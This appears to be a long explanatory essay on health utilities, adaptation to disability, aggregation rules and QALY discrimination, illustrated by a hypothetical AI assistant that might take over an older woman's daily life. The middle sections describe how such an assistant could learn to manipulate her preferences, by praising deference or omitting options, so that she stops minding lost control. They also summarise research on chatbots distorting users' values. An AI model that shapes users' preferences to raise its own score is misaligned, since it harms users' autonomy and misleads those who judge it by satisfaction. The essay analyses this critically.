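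Over six months, life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7 rose from 4.06 to 4.52 among patients with permanent ostomies and fell from 4.44 to 3.95 among those with reversible ones. Ratings on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best) rose from 5.57 to 6.89 in the permanent group and fell from 5.80 to 5.29 in the reversible group. The two groups reported similar trouble with leaks and other symptoms. Smith and colleagues suggest that people who hope to recover may put off coming to terms with their condition, or may keep comparing their current life with the one they expect to get back.

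Only 33 people in the study gave usable answers both at the start and at six months, and only 14 of them had reversible ostomies. Surgeons had already reversed the ostomies of 13 others, and the researchers left out their later answers, so the people still waiting may have been the ones whose recovery had gone badly.

If the finding holds up, a woman who can't take back control of her day from an AI assistant may settle into the arrangement more easily than one who can. A company that judged its product by users' satisfaction after six months might then find that removing the off switch improved the score. Nobody should remove it, though, because the option is worth having even if it makes people less content. For the same reason, Smith and colleagues don't think doctors should recommend permanent ostomies when temporary ones are possible.

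### Feelings, values and the scale

Suppose a man loses the use of his legs and rates his life at 4 out of 10 a month later. After two years he rates it at 7. He may feel better day to day. His values may have changed, so that he cares less about running and more about music. Or he may be using the scale differently. If he now compares himself with other people in wheelchairs, he might give a 7 to a life he would once have rated 5. Researchers call it response shift when changes in a person's values or use of the scale alter their answers.

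Outsiders' failure to account for adaptation is a separate problem, because it affects their predictions and not the man's own ratings. A healthy person who imagines only the first month in a wheelchair will predict a rating of 4 for the rest of the man's life.

All of these can widen the gap between patients and the public, but they have different implications for the weights. If the man feels better, his later rating accurately reflects his feelings, and healthy people who predicted otherwise were mistaken. If he has only changed how he uses the scale, the rise from 4 to 7 overstates his recovery. If his values have changed, both ratings may accurately reflect what he cared about at the time, and somebody has to decide which set of values counts.

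A common check is to ask him, after two years, to rate his first month again. If he now says 2 instead of 4, what he means by a given number has probably changed, and comparing this new rating with one of his current life made on the same day avoids the problem. But this relies on his memory, which may also be distorted. In *Misremembering colostomies?* by Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), former patients whose normal bowel function had returned gave life with a colostomy lower utilities than current patients did. Both groups had lived with one, so lack of experience can't explain the difference.

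Some evidence suggests that changed use of the scale doesn't fully explain adaptation. Riis and colleagues couldn't rule out such a change in their dialysis patients, but they cite earlier work in which the gap between patients and others grew when the points on the scale were clearly defined. Oswald and Powdthavee argue that if disabled people fully adjusted their standards, long-standing disability would no longer lower their satisfaction, but it does. This result counts against complete adjustment but is consistent with partial adjustment.

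*Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability* (Stockel, 2023) studied 9,543 people in the UK who developed a long-standing illness or disability. Their life satisfaction and their ratings of their own health both fell sharply and then partly recovered, but satisfaction recovered more. So people seem to become more content with their lives while still recognising that their health is poor. An agency that measures health would therefore see less adaptation in the same people than one that measures happiness.

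*The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, a philosophical paper, argues that people adapt through judgement, coping strategies and features of their surroundings, not only in the way they get used to a smell. The man in the wheelchair may be happier because his council built a ramp. His recovery is real, but it would end if someone removed the ramp, and it's no guide to how people manage in a town without one.

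### Telling people about adaptation

If outsiders give low values because they forget about adaptation, reminding them should raise the values. Researchers have tried this in several ways, with mixed results.

In *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005) gave 359 people an online person trade-off between saving the lives of people with paraplegia and saving healthy people. Some respondents considered patients who already had paraplegia, and others considered patients who would develop it. Half of each group first thought about how they had coped with bad events and how they might cope with paraplegia. This exercise raised the value they placed on saving both kinds of patient. It also nearly removed the difference between the two values, which had presumably existed because people pictured the shock of a new injury.

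The same researchers then tried an adaptation exercise with 1,117 Americans, who valued four chronic conditions by standard gamble and time trade-off. *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations* (Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel, 2008) reports that the exercise made no difference to the utilities, although people who expected a condition to upset them less over time gave it higher ones. The researchers speculate that thinking about adaptation changes what people expect to feel but not how much they would give up to avoid the condition. Another possibility is that the exercise in the first study changed people's sense of fairness more than their view of paraplegia.

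*The impact of disease adaptation information on general population values* (McTaggart Cowan, Tsuchiya and O'Cathain, 2010) used recordings of real patients instead of introspection. Interviewers visited 200 people in South Yorkshire and asked them to value mild, moderate and severe rheumatoid arthritis by time trade-off over 25 years and on a rating scale. Half of them valued the states both before and after listening to recordings of three patients. In the recordings, a woman describes hiding her pain from her family, another patient has taken up swimming and can now swim a mile, and a third explains how to live with arthritis instead of fighting it.

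Values for most of the states rose after the recordings. People might have raised their answers to please the interviewer, so the other half of the sample heard the recordings before giving any values. Their first answers did not differ significantly from the first group's second answers, which suggests the recordings had a real effect. Younger and healthier people changed their answers most. Seeing the values patients had given, after hearing the recordings, changed only people's time trade-off value for severe arthritis.

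The choice of recordings is a weakness, as McTaggart Cowan and colleagues acknowledge. The recordings came from a website meant to support patients, so they probably over-represent people who cope well, and the patients' arthritis didn't match the severity of the states respondents were valuing. Respondents also didn't know that the states described arthritis until they heard the recordings, and the name alone may have changed some answers.

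People can also expect too much adaptation. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2012) found that people with new disabilities expected to improve significantly but reported little improvement. So newly disabled people may overestimate how quickly they will cope, even though healthy people may underestimate how well others cope.

Someone deciding whether to let an assistant run her day would benefit from hearing recordings of people who have tried it. But a company that sells the assistant has an incentive to choose people who adapted well. A fair set of recordings would also include people who gave it up and people who stayed with it unhappily.

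### Is contentment always good evidence?

Philosophers also worry that people who adapt may be content because they have stopped hoping for anything better. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He argues that this preference is a poor guide to the fox's welfare because it exists only to make frustration bearable. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. Elster contrasts it with a preference learned from experience. Someone who has tried city life and prefers the country will still prefer it when a city flat becomes available, while someone who was only making the best of country life will change their mind.

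Amartya Sen made a similar argument about poverty. People who have been deprived all their lives may learn to want little and take pleasure in small comforts, so a government that measured only satisfaction would conclude that they needed little help. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the point by studying women in India, some of whom had come to see their husbands' violence as something women have to endure. She concluded that governments should secure basic capabilities for everyone, including some control over their surroundings, whether or not people complain about lacking them. People can then decide which of these capabilities to use.

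The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that it begs the question to treat disabled people's contentment as sour grapes too. She defends the view that physical disability is a way of being different and doesn't by itself make a life worse. To call a disabled person's satisfaction adaptive, a critic has to assume that she has settled for something bad, but her testimony is meant to help determine whether disability is bad. Critics who started out convinced that being gay was a misfortune could dismiss gay people's happiness by the same reasoning.

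Barnes's reply allows that a contented person may not be well off, but a critic who claims this needs evidence beyond their own dislike of the person's condition. Some of that evidence could come from how the preference formed, such as whether the person had other options and knew about them. It could also come from whether she would change her mind if a new option appeared.

The dialysis patients show why it helps to distinguish moods from preferences. Their moods were about as good as anyone's, but they still believed they would have been happier without kidney disease. They hadn't persuaded themselves that healthy kidneys weren't worth wanting, so there is little reason to dismiss their good moods as a result of adaptive preferences.

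The public's preferences can also be questioned. In *Valuing Health* (2019), Zameska argues that respecting people requires respecting only their autonomous preferences, and that preferences about imagined health states don't qualify because people are so bad at predicting how they would feel. ("Autonomous" here describes how someone formed a preference, whereas the autonomy at stake with the assistant is control over daily life.) The argument may rule out too many preferences, since people choose careers and marriages on equally shaky predictions and nobody thinks that others may therefore overrule them. But it undermines the idea that healthy people's answers are a neutral standard for correcting patients' answers.

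In *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*, Menzel, Dolan and colleagues (2002) reject relying only on actual patients or only on people imagining themselves as patients. They argue that even if the public should have the final say, it has to understand the values of patients who have adapted. According to *Health and happiness research topics*, using only adapted feelings would also imply that curing a disability that no longer affects someone's wellbeing is worth nothing, a conclusion many people resist.

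### A loss that fades

Using the loss a person feels afterwards, rather than the loss she predicts beforehand, can reverse a decision. In this example with invented figures, the woman's assistant could take over her day for ten years, which would add 0.10 a year to her wellbeing through fewer falls and missed tablets. Before it starts, she judges that losing control over her daily life would lower her wellbeing by 0.30 a year. Once it has started, she feels a loss of 0.30 in the first year and 0.05 in each of the next nine.

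| | Gain over ten years | Loss over ten years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged beforehand | 10 × 0.10 = 1.0 | 10 × 0.30 = 3.0 | Loses by 2.0 |
| Felt at the time | 10 × 0.10 = 1.0 | 0.30 + 9 × 0.05 = 0.75 | Wins by 0.25 |

The result in the second row is fragile because the takeover is better only if the loss in later years is below about 0.078. In the British survey, between a third and a half of the loss from disability faded. If her loss faded by half, to 0.15 a year, the total would be 1.65 and the takeover would be worse by both measures. Nobody knows whether people adapt to losing control as they do to disability, but a designer would need evidence of unusually strong adaptation to justify a takeover.

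Whether the gain outweighs the felt loss also depends on how long the person lives. Over $n$ years the gain is $0.10n$ and the felt loss is $0.30 + 0.05(n-1)$, which are equal at five years. A woman of 82 with four years left would go through the unpleasant first year without living long enough to make up for it.

Designers would also have to find out why her reported loss fell from 0.30 to 0.05. If she had overlooked her own ability to adapt, her first estimate was a bad forecast and she might thank the assistant for going ahead. If half the fall came from a change in how she uses the scale, her true later loss is 0.175 a year and the total is about 1.9, nearly twice the gain. If she has come to care less about running her own life, the figures can't settle whether her earlier or later preferences should decide. And if running her own life is good in itself, the loss may not have faded.

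A trial period wouldn't settle the matter. After three months she would still be in the bad first year and would probably say no. After three years she might say yes, but the trial would have produced the preference it was supposed to test.

### When the assistant changes what she wants

A patient's illness stays the same whether or not the patient learns to live with it, but developers can train an AI system on its users' reactions, and it may then learn to change users so that they react well. In the example, the takeover scores 0.25 when the loss is measured as she feels it. If the assistant could get her to stop minding from the first day, the loss would drop to 0.5 and the score would double to 0.5. Without anyone programming it to, the assistant could do this by praising her whenever she leaves a decision to it, or by never mentioning outings she might have gone on.

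Micah Carroll and colleagues analysed this problem in their 2024 paper *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual mathematics of AI training assumes that a person's reward function, a rule for how good each outcome is for them, stays fixed. In the paper's model, the reward function can change over time, and the AI system's actions can affect how it changes. The paper shows that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want.

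They also compared eight definitions of what it would mean for a system to serve someone whose preferences change. Three of them give these results for the woman, with the same gain of 1.0 in each case:

| Preferences used to judge all ten years | Cost of lost control | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the start | 3.0 | Advises |
| Those she has at each moment | 0.75 | Takes over |
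| Those she has at the end | 0.5 | Takes over |

Using her preferences at each moment, or at the end, gives the assistant a reason to change them. Using her starting preferences removes that reason but ties her to views she might outgrow for good reasons, such as finding that she enjoys having someone else do the accounts. A stricter rule would let the assistant act only if her past and future selves would all approve. That rules out the takeover, but it could also rule out a lot of useful help. Carroll and colleagues found that each of the eight definitions either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious, and they suspect there may be no straightforward solution.

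Training a system to care only about the near future partly helps. An assistant judged only on the first year would gain 0.10 and lose 0.30 by taking over, so it would leave her in charge. Taking over would raise its score only if it were judged over a long enough period to benefit from her adaptation. But a short horizon doesn't help if influence works quickly, and it makes the assistant worse at anything that needs patience, such as encouraging her to do exercises that hurt at first.

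There is still little evidence on how AI use affects people's control over their own lives. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or with no tools. The chatbot users felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. The study was small and covered only essay writing, and feeling less ownership of an essay is very different from losing control of one's day.

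*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, looked at ordinary use on a much larger scale. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, make value judgements for them or lead them to act against their own values. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though the rate was higher when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. In some conversations the chatbot wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. The study measured potential harm, so it can't show how many people's values changed. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential, so a company that trained its chatbot on such ratings could encourage the behaviour.

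The assistant's designers could use Elster's test by regularly handing control back to the woman. Every few months, she could run her own days for a week before the assistant asked whether she wanted it to resume. If she said yes so soon after managing alone, her preference would look more like learning than like sour grapes. But the test works only while she can still manage without the assistant. A woman who hasn't paid a bill for three years may ask for the assistant back because she has forgotten how to pay one, so the weeks off would have to start early and come often enough to keep her in practice.

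## How should differing answers be combined?

After designers decide whose answers to use and when to ask for them, they still have to handle disagreement. A value set averages the answers. If half the respondents value a year with severe pain at 0.8 and the other half at 0.2, the value set gives 0.5, which no respondent chose.

In *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, Manski and Mullahy (2026) call it indefensible to treat adding up utilities as the only reasonable way to evaluate policies. Both economists advised on the new UK value set, Manski on its steering group and Mullahy on its quality-control team, and they say this experience partly prompted the paper.

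### What adding utilities assumes

Averaging treats a gain of 0.2 as equally valuable whoever gets it. Researchers can partly test this within one person's answers, by asking whether a move from 0.2 to 0.4 is worth as much as a move from 0.6 to 0.8. They can't test it between people, because nobody can live both lives and compare them. Health economists instead put everybody on the same scale, from being dead to full health. This has an egalitarian appeal, but it doesn't show that a healthy year matters equally to everyone.

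It also gives some respondents more influence than others. Suppose two people disagree about whether extreme pain is worse than being unable to walk:

| | Worst state | Extreme pain | Unable to walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | −1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second person | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average | −0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

On average, pain comes out worse, as the first person thinks. But each person puts the two problems a fifth of their own range apart, measured from full health to the worst state. The average matches the first person's ranking only because they think the worst state is so terrible, which stretches all their values.

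Relative utilitarianism removes this advantage by rescaling each person's values so that their worst state is 0 and their best is 1. Pain then scores 0.4 for the first person and 0.6 for the second, while being unable to walk scores 0.6 and 0.4, so both states average 0.5. The rescaling would also assign equal gains to the two patients in the earlier example who were competing for one therapy place. Schneider's *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health* lists work with colleagues on applying this approach to health.

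But the rescaling changes the score for being dead, which becomes 0.5 for the first person and −1 for the second. An agency would need another rule to use these scores to value extra years of life. The method also assumes that everyone's full range matters equally, which is unfair to the first person if the worst state really would be far worse for them than for the second.

### Mean, median and worst-off

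Suppose a company is choosing the default setting of an AI assistant for five users and can predict how satisfied each would be with their life, from 0 to 10. The figures are invented.

| Default | Users' scores | Mean | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over | 1, 6, 9, 9, 9 | 6.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Asks first | 4, 7, 7, 9, 10 | 7.4 | 7 | 4 |
| Only advises | 6, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6.2 | 6 | 6 |

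If the company uses the mean score, the assistant should ask first. If it uses the median, the middle user's score, the assistant should take over. If it wants the worst-off user to do as well as possible, a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, the assistant should only advise.

Each rule can give results that are hard to accept. The median for taking over would still be 9 if the two least satisfied users both fell to 0. Under the worst-off rule, making the fifth user very slightly better off would justify a large loss for the other four. The mean includes every user's score, but it gives a point gained by the user at 1 the same weight as a point gained by a user at 9.

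A compromise is to give each extra point less value as a person's score rises, then take the mean. With logarithms, for example, going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 5 to 10. Taking over is then as good as all five users scoring 5.3. The equivalent score is 7.1 for asking first and 6.2 for only advising, so only advising now ranks above taking over. The ordinary mean minus the equivalent score is how much average satisfaction the company would give up to make everyone equal, which is 1.5 points for taking over.

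### A health service that used quantiles

The median is a type of quantile. The 10% quantile, for instance, is the score that a tenth of people are at or below. Manski and Mullahy propose that a planner could choose a quantile and pick the policy that maximizes it. A planner who cares more about inequality would choose a lower quantile, and the lowest possible one gives Rawls's rule.

Quantiles depend only on the order of people's values, so researchers need to know less about each person. Suppose 35% of respondents prefer six healthy years to ten years with some illness, and 60% prefer seven healthy years to those ten. The median value of a year with the illness is then between 0.6 and 0.7. Extreme answers also affect quantiles less than they affect the mean. In the earlier example, a single answer of −39 pulled the mean far below zero, but the median stays at 0.3 however low that answer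 goes.

This would avoid a weakness that Manski and Mullahy see in the statistics behind the UK value set. The Tobit model assumes that values follow a bell curve with the same spread throughout, and its estimates can be badly wrong if they don't. Estimating a median doesn't require this assumption as long as fewer than half of the answers are at the lower limit. Lower quantiles are harder to estimate. If 15% of respondents give a state the lowest permitted score of −1, we know only that the 10% quantile is −1 or below.

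A health service that switched to quantiles would need more than a new table of weights. Suppose a patient spends a year in state X and a year in state Y, and three respondents value them as follows:

| | X | Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Second respondent | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Third respondent | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Median | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

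The mean values of the two states add up to the mean total, so an agency that wants an average can work from a value set. The medians add up to 0.8, but the median total is 1.1. To find a median number of QALYs, the agency would need to combine each respondent's own values with data on how patients' health changes over time.

The choice of rule could also reverse funding decisions. In a simulation from an earlier version of Manski and Mullahy's paper, people in full health have a 5% chance of dying each year for ten years. They average 7.62 QALYs, but the median is 10 because about 60% of them survive all ten years. If a £20,000 drug cut the yearly risk to 2%, the mean would rise to 8.96, so the drug would cost about £15,000 per QALY. The 10% quantile would rise from 2 to 5. The drug would show no benefit under a rule based on the median, which would stay at 10, or on the worst-off, who would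 stay at 0 because a few people would still die in the first year.

A rising median doesn't guarantee that most people benefit. If three people's scores change from 1, 5 and 9 to 8, 4 and 6 respectively, the median rises from 5 to 6 although two of them are worse off. Medians can also be unstable when opinion splits into two similar-sized groups, as in the ICECAP-A survey, because a few people changing sides can move the median from one group's view to the other's. Manski and Mullahy don't say which quantile a health service should use. Their example is simulated, so it can't show how many real decisions would change.

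### Is every point of life satisfaction worth the same?

Outside health, some economists want governments to compare policies by their effect on life satisfaction. They measure this effect in WELLBYs, or wellbeing-adjusted life years. *The WELLBY* (2024), by Paul Frijters and colleagues, presents the unit as a measure of social value and progress. One WELLBY is one point on the 0 to 10 life satisfaction scale for one person for one year. *To WELLBY or not to WELLBY*, from the Happier Lives Institute, gives the example of Alice, who gains one WELLBY if she goes from 3 to 4 for a year, or from 3 to 5 for half a year. The measure is linear, so she would also gain one by going from 8 to 9 for a year. Ranking the assistant's default settings by WELLBYs therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the mean.

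HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021), which is marked as not government policy, recommends valuing a WELLBY at £13,000, in a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The lower figure comes from the government's value for a QALY, £70,158 in 2019 prices. The paper assumes that a person with no health problems scores about 8 and that a life at 1 is as bad as being dead, so a QALY is worth seven WELLBYs and each WELLBY is worth about £10,000. The upper figure comes from a survey of what people would pay for more life satisfaction.

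The Treasury paper defends linear weighting as simple and fair, since a point has the same value whoever gains it. It also cites research suggesting that people treat the steps on the scale as equal. A pilot survey of 128 people by the Happier Lives Institute found tentative support for this. But the Treasury paper acknowledges that its approach gives no extra weight to people who start with low wellbeing. The What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Measuring Wellbeing Series* (2020) also proposes life satisfaction as a common currency, and discusses giving more weight to reducing misery.

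Equal steps on a scale don't have to be equally important. A person could agree that going from 3 to 4 is as big a change as going from 8 to 9, and still think a government should prioritise the first. A defender of the WELLBY could reply that this is a judgement about fairness, not about how much wellbeing each person gains. That may be right, but a government that maximises total wellbeing leaves that judgement out.

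Tessa Peasgood and colleagues used time trade-off to test the linear assumption in an unpublished 2018 study of about 75 people in the UK. Respondents' answers implied that each extra point was worth slightly less than the one before. They considered a life at about 2 out of 10 as bad as being dead, though they found very low scores hard to imagine.

The position of that zero point matters when a policy extends life. An extra year for someone at 7 is worth seven WELLBYs if the zero point is 0, six if it is 1, as the Treasury paper assumes, and five if it is 2, which is Peasgood's figure. The Happier Lives Institute's pilot put the zero point at 1.3. The Treasury paper argues that 2 is too high because far more people report scores of 2 or lower than take their own lives. This is weak evidence, because people have many reasons to go on living besides their own satisfaction.

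### What people would give up for equality

Peasgood's respondents thought only about their own lives. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, asked 300 people in the UK to take risks both for themselves and for society. They ran the survey online in April 2025, with quotas for age, sex and party support.

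Participants read about five people, labelled A to E, whose careers, relationships and fitness ranged from excellent to very poor. The median guesses at these people's life satisfaction were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Half the participants guessed before the gambles and half afterwards, and the order made no systematic difference to the results.

In the personal gambles, a participant might choose between living like B for certain and a medical treatment that would lead to a life like A's if it worked or C's if it failed. The chance of failure started at 1 in 2. If the participant refused the treatment, it dropped to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, and eventually to 1 in a million. In the policymaker's version, one policy gave everyone a life like B's, and the other gave some people a life like A's and the rest a life like C's. Participants knew that the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would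 gain or lose.

If someone is indifferent when the chance of failure is $p$, the fall from B to C matters to them

$$\lambda = \frac{u_B - u_C}{u_A - u_B} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

times as much as the rise from B to A. The typical participant took a 1 in 5 risk for themselves but refused 1 in 2. The researchers placed the point of indifference between the two, at about 0.32, which makes $\lambda$ about 2.2. As a policymaker, the typical participant took a 1 in 10 risk but refused 1 in 5, which makes it 6.1. When the bad outcome was death, the policymaker's figure rose to 30.6.

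With the gambles involving death excluded, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk and 87% were averse to inequality. Nearly three quarters were more cautious for society than for themselves, although the two aversions were correlated (0.62). Inequality aversion was almost uncorrelated with left-right politics (−0.05), and the sample was large enough to rule out more than a weak link. Cooper and colleagues suggest that questions about satisfaction, unlike questions about money, don't prompt people to repeat their party's position.

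The researchers then worked out what equal level of satisfaction would be as good as the actual spread of scores in the UK, where the mean was 7.45:

| Gambles used | Mean of participants' utilities | Median of participants' utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Personal risk | 6.99 | 6.80 |
| Inequality | 6.53 | 5.69 |

To calculate the means, they divided each participant's utilities by the standard deviation of those utilities across current UK scores, so that everyone had equal influence. A different reference population would have given participants different weights. The lowest figure implies that a typical participant would give up almost 1.8 points of average satisfaction for complete equality. But the median curve is nearly flat at the levels where most people in the UK are, so this participant would see little difference between losing 0.9 points and losing 1.8.

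These large effects come partly from chaining the gambles. Someone with a $\lambda$ of 6.1 at every step values raising a person from 2 to 4 more than 220 times (6.1³) as much as raising a person from 8 to 10. Nobody asked participants whether they would accept that exchange. The survey included extra gambles to check the personal answers, and the model fitted well for 53% of participants, but the survey had no such check for the policymaker's answers. The personal gambles also always came first, so the order may have contributed to the difference between the two sets of answers.

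When the researchers corrected for probability weighting using typical figures from earlier research, the equal levels rose to between 6.71 and 7.15. That correction is a guess, because they found no research measuring how people weigh probabilities below 1%. The finding that people are averse to inequality seems much more reliable than any particular number for the UK.

About 17% of participants didn't complete all the main gambles. Some said they lacked context or were uncomfortable deciding for others or about death. Without the lethal gambles, 90% finished. The calculations leave out people who couldn't decide, so anyone who thinks such trades are wrong has no effect on the result. The survey also gave participants no way to say that E's life was worse than being dead. Most participants were reluctant to risk death even from a satisfaction of 2, the level Peasgood's respondents considered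 no better than being dead.

### Caution on other people's behalf

In the 2025 preprint of the study, Cooper and colleagues also recommend that AI systems be more cautious when they decide for others, especially for large populations, because people were more careful with others' lives than with their own. They want limits that a system can't cross to increase total utility, since people don't think human rights should depend on a utility calculation. They also recommend that no system that needs these utilities operate without human supervision, "certainly not at the present time, and perhaps never".

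The advice about caution suits a company choosing a default setting for a million users, some of whom would do badly under it. In the example with five users, it would count against taking over, which leaves one of them at 1. It helps less in deciding whether the 82-year-old woman's assistant should let her walk on an icy pavement. Caution favours keeping her in if the outcome to avoid is a broken hip, but letting her go if it is a life that someone else runs. The survey doesn't show which is worse, because none of its five descriptions mentioned who made the person's decisions.

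A cautious choice made for her may also differ from the one she would make. The typical participant accepted a 1 in 5 chance of a worse life for themselves but refused the same odds when deciding as a policymaker. An assistant that applied the policymaker's standard to her would turn down risks she might gladly take.

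## Do quality-adjusted measures discriminate against disabled people?

A value set applies the same weights to everyone, including people who have lived with a disability for decades and rate their own lives much higher than those weights imply. Disabled people and their organisations have objected to this since the 1980s. Their objections have led to legal limits on the use of QALYs in the United States, but NICE still relies on them.

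### Ten more years at 0.6

Suppose a drug costs £200,000 per patient and extends each patient's life by ten years. For people who spend those years in full health, it gains 10 × 1 = 10 QALYs and costs £20,000 per QALY. For people with a permanent disability whose utility is 0.6, it gains 10 × 0.6 = 6 QALYs and costs about £33,300 per QALY. The drug extends both groups' lives equally, but only the first figure is below £25,000 per QALY, the threshold under which NICE committees normally base their decision on the cost-effectiveness estimate.

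Agencies seldom divide patients with the same cancer according to whether they also use a wheelchair. The problem is more serious when a disease disables nearly everyone who has it. Browne, Cryer and Stevens (2021), in *Is the QALY Fit for Purpose?*, describe a model of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that progressively weakens the muscles. The model gave a utility of 0.21 to the period soon after patients lose the ability to walk, and the highest utility a patient could reach was 0.73. Ten more years at 0.21 would gain 2.1 QALYs. At £25,000 per QALY, that would justify spending £52,500, compared with £250,000 for ten years in full health. (The Partnership to Improve Patient Care, or PIPC, an American coalition that campaigns against QALYs, funded the paper, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on who paid for it.)

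The philosopher John Harris argued in 1987 that quality-adjusted measures put disabled people in double jeopardy, because they first have the bad luck to be disabled and then get lower priority for life-saving treatment. He argued that people who want to go on living have an equal claim to be saved, whatever their quality of life.

Peter Singer and colleagues replied in 1995 with a version of the veil of ignorance. Suppose a hospital can save only one of two patients, and someone has an even chance of being either. Saving the patient without the disability would yield 10 QALYs, and saving the disabled patient would yield 6. That person can expect 5 QALYs if the hospital always saves the patient without the disability, 3 if it always saves the disabled patient, and 4 if it tosses a coin. A self-interested person would therefore want the hospital to always save the patient without the disability.

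This reply depends on what the 0.6 measures. In a time trade-off, it means people would give up four years out of ten to be rid of the disability, so it measures how much they would value a cure. But the disabled patient's choice is between ten years with the disability and death, and the patient may want those ten years as much as anyone else would. An agency could therefore use 0.6 as the value of a year when comparing treatments that improve health, but refuse to use it when deciding whose life to extend.

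Defenders of QALYs also point out that the weights rate health states, not persons, so anyone's weight would fall if they became paralysed and rise if they were cured. Clyde Terry, a member of the National Council on Disability (NCD), an independent US federal agency, objects in NCD's *Federal study finds certain health care cost-effectiveness measures discriminate* (2019) that the method starts by "counting a person with a disability as less than whole". The defenders are right that a utility isn't a judgement of anybody's worth. But if a disability is permanent, every year that a treatment adds to the person's life gets the lower weight, so the treatment still gets a lower priority.

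### Weights from people without the disability

Lawyers at the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF) argue in *Pharmaceutical Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* that the problem comes from the public, who often confuse disability with ill health and underestimate disabled people's quality of life, and that the weights reflect these mistakes. Research on adaptation partly supports this, since healthy people expected dialysis to affect mood far more than it seemed to.

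Public surveys include some disabled people, but few with any particular condition. A representative sample of 1,200 adults would include about one person with a condition that affects one in a thousand. Lundberg, in *Disability and Health State Utility Values*, points out that a group's views have little effect on a survey's results when its members are a minority of respondents. Lundberg, who is disabled, also notes that samples often over-represent white people, although disabled people of colour tend to face the greatest barriers.

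Lundberg's most interesting objection is that utilities don't separate the effects of an impairment from the effects of a person's surroundings. Two women who can't walk would both get the worst score for mobility, even if one lives in a flat with a lift and works in an accessible office while the other lives up three flights of stairs and rarely goes out. The second woman will probably report worse problems with her usual activities, and an analyst could easily attribute the whole loss to her legs and look for a drug when she might gain more from a ground-floor flat. Lundberg wants researchers to ask what is causing the loss before they assume it is the health condition, but isn't against treating disabled people.

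The same problem affects the people who supply the weights. Respondents in a town with few ramps may expect life in a wheelchair to be worse than respondents in a more accessible town would, so their answers may poorly reflect life in a wheelchair elsewhere.

Members of the public also disagree widely about such states. Browne and colleagues cite a Canadian survey that included a state with some trouble with self-care and usual activities, along with extreme anxiety or depression. The median value was 0.5, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.338 to 0.725.

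Using disabled people's own ratings would make added years worth more but leave less room for treatment to improve a score. In slides for a webinar on rare diseases, PIPC points out that this makes it harder to show that treatment helps people who have good support. If a woman with good equipment and reliable assistants rates her life at 0.9, a drug that strengthens her arms can add at most 0.1 a year.

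### When a death counts as a gain

The current UK value set assigns −0.567 to the worst EQ-5D profile, so ten more years in that state count as −5.67 QALYs. On these figures, a treatment that kept someone alive in that state would do harm even if it were free, and the person's death would be a gain.

Schneider's 2022 paper *The QALY is ableist* argues that it is unethical to apply such weights to people who are actually in poor health or disabled. The weights come from the general public, and a person in that health state may badly want to live. Schneider calls the practice "unequivocally ableist" and wants it to stop.

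One response is to raise every negative weight to zero. Added years would then never count as a loss, but the agency would undervalue relief for the people suffering most. If a treatment moves someone from −0.5 to 0.2 for a year, it gains 0.7 QALYs with the negative weight and only 0.2 without it. The agency would also ignore respondents who sincerely said they would rather die than live in that state.

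But those respondents were talking about their own lives. Their answers are a good reason to let them refuse treatment if they ever reach that state, but not to withhold treatment from someone else who wants it. An agency could keep negative weights for measuring relief from suffering and never use them to value survival.

The US Department of Health and Human Services makes a similar distinction in its rule on medical treatment, *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024). It discusses a man with Alzheimer's disease who has pneumonia and needs a ventilator. His husband asks for one, but the doctor refuses, believing the man's life is no longer worth prolonging. The department considers this illegal discrimination if the doctor would normally ventilate a patient with pneumonia. The doctor may still refuse on the ground that the ventilator wouldn't work,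 and may tell the couple about his concerns as long as he doesn't pressure them.

The average score is positive even among people in England who rate their health as very bad. An agency that uses group averages will therefore seldom face Schneider's problem directly, but a computer system that scored people one at a time would face it regularly.

### Do disabled patients lose out in practice?

Many treatments for disabled people improve their lives without extending them, and an agency that stopped using QALYs and counted only years of life would give these treatments no value. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American organisation that assesses whether drug prices are reasonable, used this argument against NCD's 2019 report. ICER also said that abandoning QALYs would mean ignoring what patients say about their own quality of life, and accused NCD of assuming that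 any price a drug company sets is fair.

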